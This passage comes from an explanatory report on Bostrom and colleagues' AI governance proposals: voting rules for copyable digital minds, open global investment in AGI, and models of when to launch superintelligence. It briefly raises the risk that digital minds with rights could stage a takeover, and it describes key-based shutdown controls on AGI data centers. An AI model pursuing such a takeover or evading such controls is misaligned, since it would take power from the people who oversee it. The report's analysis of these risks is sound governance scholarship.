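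The authors preferred controls on creating new minds. One option was to require would-be parents to set aside enough money to give a new mind an adequate life. In a growing economy, society could also allow some children without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Minds that support themselves could still drive wages down, as in a scenario Hanson had studied, and the authors thought preventing this would require global coordination.

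Copying would also threaten democracy. If digital minds could vote on equal terms, a candidate's supporters could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues described three possible responses:

- deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that are functionally and subjectively equivalent to humans;
- restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote;
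- accept that voting power will go to those who are able and willing to pay for copies.

Denying AIs the vote has a moral downside. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates this with Emma, an imagined AI whose cognitive makeup resembles an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or make binding contracts on her own. If she has interests like a human's, she has a similar claim to a say. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people property and contract rights, but it also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

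A version of the first response would make votes hereditary. Current voters would keep their votes, and their existing children would each get one when they came of age. Anyone who later created a new person, digital or biological, would split their vote with that person. If a voter made 999 copies of themselves and divided the vote equally, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote. Copying would therefore bring no political advantage, but a person's influence would depend on how many relatives they had. Companies have no votes to split, and Bostrom and colleagues did not explain what would happen to a mind created by one.

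They also discussed Hanson's proposal to give faster minds more votes. This would make it pointless to run many slow, cheap copies, but it would favor minds that can afford fast computers or whose jobs require them.

All of this depends on being able to count the voters. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), there may be no clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies or with other systems. Hereditary voting partly avoids this problem because it fixes a family's total votes, however many members the family has. It would still need a rule for merged minds that come from different families.

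### Where the requirements conflict

Bostrom and colleagues wanted a strong proposal to satisfy every desideratum to a high degree, although their method sets no priorities among them. Some of the wording softens the conflicts, such as the requirement that safety techniques not cause "excessive" delay. If researchers find such techniques in time, speed and safety conflict little. If they don't, the choice again depends on whose lives count, a disagreement that Bostrom and colleagues left to each actor's values.

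Continuity is harder to reconcile with the claims of people who are now poor. In a footnote, the authors distinguished two kinds of permutation. Suppose one person has $90 and another has $10. In a lottery for the whole $100 in which each dollar buys an equal chance, their expected holdings remain $90 and $10. If they instead draw lots for the two positions, each can expect $50, so the poorer person has a selfish reason to oppose continuity. The authors replied that people who favor redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want less inequality, which wouldn't result from a few poor people changing places with the rich. This reply addresses the egalitarian objection but not that of a poor person who would gladly take the chance. Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity would help by guaranteeing that person a decent income, though not a larger share of power.

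The most serious conflict is between conditional stabilization and the limits on concentration. An actor strong enough to stop a global catastrophe may also be strong enough to rule everyone else. Surveillance is both a possible means of stabilization and one of the developments that could help a regime keep wealth and power for itself. The continuity desideratum rules out only concentration that is "unnecessarily large", so an actor could always defend its supremacy as necessary for stability.

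Bostrom and colleagues suggested two routes to an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could be generous. The second route is compatible with a singleton, but it makes everyone depend on that actor's character. In the 2017 slides, Bostrom paired stabilization with a proposal that leading AI groups "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence". Such a commitment would ease the conflict if it held, but the 2018 text contains no mechanism for enforcing one against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage.

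## Bostrom's governance proposals from 2019 to 2026

### What followed from the chapter

There is little evidence that the chapter directly changed any policy. The University of Oxford listed it as underlying research in the 2021 case study but did not tie any specific effect to it. Oxford instead credited the 2014 book with helping to persuade the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on risks from advanced AI. It also pointed to testimony, noting for example that after Bostrom gave evidence in October 2017, a House of Lords committee recommended that AI researchers seeking grants show that they understand how others might misuse their work.

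Universities use these case studies to show as much impact as they can, so Oxford probably knew of no policy that the chapter had influenced. The chapter also came out only in 2020, the last year the case study covers, although drafts had circulated since 2016.

Flynn and Dafoe came closer to a concrete policy in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which they wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and three others. They proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good. This would provide a way to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and companies may find the promise easy to make while such profits still look unlikely. Oxford traced the idea to the 2014 book, not to the chapter.

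The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Bostrom has since published working papers about governance on his website.

### Stabilization and digital minds

Bostrom developed the case for conditional stabilization in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to get, but they would be a black ball if anyone could make one at home. A few people who wanted mass destruction could then destroy many cities, and nobody could undo the discovery.

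Any sufficiently destructive and accessible invention would create the same problem, so the argument does not depend on superintelligence. But Bostrom did not claim to have shown that such an invention is possible.

Bostrom returned to mind crime in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a draft he wrote with Carl Shulman and dates to 2020. The chapter had called for governance that minimizes the mistreatment of digital minds but gave developers few instructions. Bostrom and Shulman suggested some inexpensive steps, such as storing advanced AI systems so people could later revive them and give them better lives. Storage would keep a mistake from becoming permanent, though it would not stop a system from suffering while it runs.

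### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considered who should own and control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set the rules. Bostrom thought the industry already roughly fitted this description, so supporting OGI might mostly mean resisting proposals such as nationalization. He intended OGI for the period before full superintelligence. The paper's July 2025 version does not cite the chapter, though it cites other work by Bostrom and Dafoe.

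#### Ownership and protection from seizure

Bostrom's main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, with three classes of shares. Every share would pay the same profit, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy class A shares, while classes B and C could be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders might also receive class C shares, each of which would give them as many votes as 1,000 class A shares but only as much profit as one.

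Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares up to some high limit, such as 20 percent per country. Bostrom hoped this would give them an alternative to racing or sabotage. He also wanted charities and other organizations with a mission to benefit humanity to own a significant part of the company.

Investors will want to know that the US government won't seize the company once it becomes enormously valuable. Bostrom suggested reassuring them with public pledges, treaties and data centers in several countries. He also described a technical safeguard in which foreign governments hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals to American data centers. Suppose nine countries have keys and the machines need at least four signals to keep running. Any six countries could stop the machines by withholding their signals, but no country could do so alone.

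His main protection is ordinary property law. In the August 2025 version, in which he thanked Dafoe and others for comments, Bostrom argued that property law may be more reliable than a treaty. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to continue full atomic cooperation with Britain afterwards, but Congress ended it in 1946. Under American law, a later statute can override a treaty, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreign-owned property.

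Bostrom acknowledged that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because China is among the investors whose participation would do most to calm a race and among those most likely to lose their shares in such a crisis.

#### What the government would do

The host government would keep the power to block unsafe products, vet staff and stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would give up the power to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

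Bostrom doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up with a fast transition. He compared relying on it to running a military campaign through regulatory codes, when commanders in the field have to use their own judgment. The government might therefore need officials inside the company, a standing oversight board or even a formal partnership. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had similarly called for speed and decisiveness in their chapter. But such close involvement would also make it easier for the government to take over the company, and Bostrom accepted that shareholders might then need extra safeguards.

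#### The inequality comparison

Bostrom argued that OGI would spread ownership more widely than a nationalized American project. He measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The figure for global wealth is about 0.89, and he estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for stocks. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

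The comparison is a useful challenge to the assumption that public ownership must be fairer, but the gap is small and the figures omit factors that could change it. Bostrom expected taxes on AGI profits to widen the gap in OGI's favor, but shares in a leading AI company may be more concentrated than stocks in general. Bostrom also presented the comparison as covering both profits and influence, though the figures describe ownership better than control. If founders hold shares with 1,000 votes each, influence could be far more unequal than profits.

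Bostrom conceded that a United Nations project could be more inclusive, but he thought that governments and companies with power today would probably not agree to it, and that it would be slow and hard to secure with staff from nearly 200 countries. He had similar doubts about an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center. A consortium modeled on Intelsat, which built a global satellite network, would be more commercial. He thought some countries might prefer it to OGI because it would look more legitimate and might spare their profits from American taxes.

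#### How OGI compares with the chapter's requirements

Bostrom did not test OGI against the chapter's desiderata, so this comparison is the report's own. OGI does best on continuity. It relies on institutions that people already understand, and it would let investors buy into companies that might otherwise stay private until most of their growth was over. Investors could own a small stake in every leading company instead of betting on one winner. However, existing inequality would largely carry over into the new economy.

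It does worse on universal benefit. The girl in the Azerbaijani village would bear the same risk as a shareholder, but a right to buy shares is worth little to someone with no savings. Bostrom suggested that charities or governments could buy them for people like her. He also noted that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, everyone alive could have 10 solar systems. Such epsilon-magnanimity might well make her rich, but she would depend on somebody's generosity, whereas the chapter had argued that fairness entitled her to a share.

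Safety depends heavily on whether there is one company or several, because close rivals would face the racing problem that Bostrom had described since 2014. He took no side between the two versions, but he argued that OGI creates a double veto, because both the company and the government can stop a dangerous project. With several companies, though, one company's refusal may leave the market to another.

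OGI contributes least to stabilization. It is compatible with international agreements and a ban on rival projects, but provides neither. The single-company version might produce the decisive strategic advantage that, according to the chapter, could be necessary. Foreign shareholders would then have to trust the company and its host government not to abuse that advantage.

#### Criticisms of OGI

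Readers of the August version objected that the model would reward the wrong people. One had turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid contributing to existential risk. This reader objected to legitimizing vast gains for founders and early investors who had, in the reader's view, made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating money from people who had followed the rules. He added that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates did not approach 100 percent.

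His reply deals with confiscation better than with incentives. If people expect to keep most of the profits from a dangerous race, they have a reason to join the next one. Another reader suggested making companies legally liable for near misses and requiring them to carry insurance. This would address the incentive problem more directly and seems compatible with OGI.

Another critic pointed out that China's weaker property rights would make the model hard to reproduce there. Bostrom answered that this affected how likely a Chinese version was, not how desirable it would be. That is true, but he had recommended OGI largely because it was realistic, so the objection matters more than he implied. Replying to a reader who wanted to stop AGI altogether, he agreed that OGI would presumably be the wrong model. He also wrote that he was not strongly convinced of the proposal and wanted people to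 compare it with others.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how far a listed company can be from OGI's ideal. The structure in its October 2026 filing gives public shareholders almost no control, and a trust elects most of the board.

Bostrom's model allows shares with unequal voting rights, and Anthropic's trust resembles the mission-bound owners he hoped for. But he wanted both profits and votes to be widely distributed. A foreign government that bought Anthropic's public shares could profit without having any real say over how the company develops AGI, so it would have less reason to give up its own project.

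### When to launch superintelligence

OGI concerns how to develop AGI and leaves open whether and when to do it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered when to develop superintelligence from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he thought building superintelligence was more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

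#### The 97 percent threshold

In the simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would provide medicine that keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching if

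(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because success would raise life expectancy so much. If success raised it only to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the medicine. For someone who has only a one in ten chance of getting it and would otherwise live another 40 years, the threshold for acceptable risk would be about 77 percent. Someone with no chance of getting it would have no reason to accept any risk. The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends on everyone, or nearly everyone, benefiting.

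#### Waiting for safer systems

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people continue to die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results for the wait that maximizes life expectancy:

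| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful. Rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless. The published wait for an initial risk of 95 percent and yearly progress of 1 percent is 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula yields about 31, so the published figure appears to be an error.

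These waits still leave a substantial risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the launch then still has about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would lower that chance by only about two percentage points, and 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime, so someone who counts only existing people's life expectancy would launch at that point. Caring about future generations as well would give them a strong reason to keep waiting.

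Other assumptions change the answer moderately. In the same example, valuing each later year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding some aversion to gambling with one's life then raises it to 8.4 years.

Bostrom also expected safety research to speed up once a system capable of AGI existed, because researchers could test that system and use it in their work. The largest gains might come within months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. A pause would therefore be most useful after developers had built the system but before they deployed it widely. He summarized this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of the model, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

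Bostrom warned that pauses could go wrong in practice. One that came too early might discredit later ones, and a ban might push development into military programs or less cooperative countries. Enforcing a ban could also require a powerful control apparatus, the same danger that conditional stabilization raises. He preferred a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since the pause would end when a rival caught up. But he noted that any current lead was only months long, so such a pause might be shorter than his models recommend.

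#### How this differs from the chapter

Bostrom had already observed in his 2014 book that a person-affecting view favors faster development, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book. The chapter made a similar point, that people who hope to live long enough to benefit have a selfish reason to favor speed. Its footnote about waiting until "death's door" has a counterpart in the 2026 models, where caring less about distant years usually lengthens the wait unless life after AGI would be much better.

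In the chapter, the goals were to benefit people now alive and to secure the long-term future, and safety was a separate requirement. The emphasis changed in the timing paper, where safety matters only because a catastrophe would shorten existing lives. Bostrom left the analysis that includes future generations for later work, although *Astronomical Waste* suggests that such an analysis would favor much longer delays.

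#### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), found the paper reckless. He had regarded Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk and was shocked to see him publish a case for speed that ignored future generations. Bostrom had stated this omission openly, but Häggström called the statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown the conclusions as mere calculations while policy-makers took them as advice. Häggström thought Bostrom was responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since one that considered future generations might never appear.

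Häggström also doubted that most people would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Many care about their descendants or humanity's survival, but the models mostly measure the length and quality of existing lives. He thought developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and objected that Bostrom had written nothing about consent.

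Bostrom answered similar criticisms from other readers. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what each part implies. He began the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that the best timeline overall would depend on important factors he had not covered. In the paper itself, he concluded that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

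This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the 97 percent threshold as Bostrom's own recommendation. It defends his presentation less convincingly, because he called the surgery analogy the appropriate one without limiting it to the person-affecting view. When a reader raised the patient's preferences, he replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that an analysis of the tradeoffs could still inform it. But a patient can avoid the risks of surgery by refusing it, while a person who objects to superintelligence would still face the danger if others launched it.
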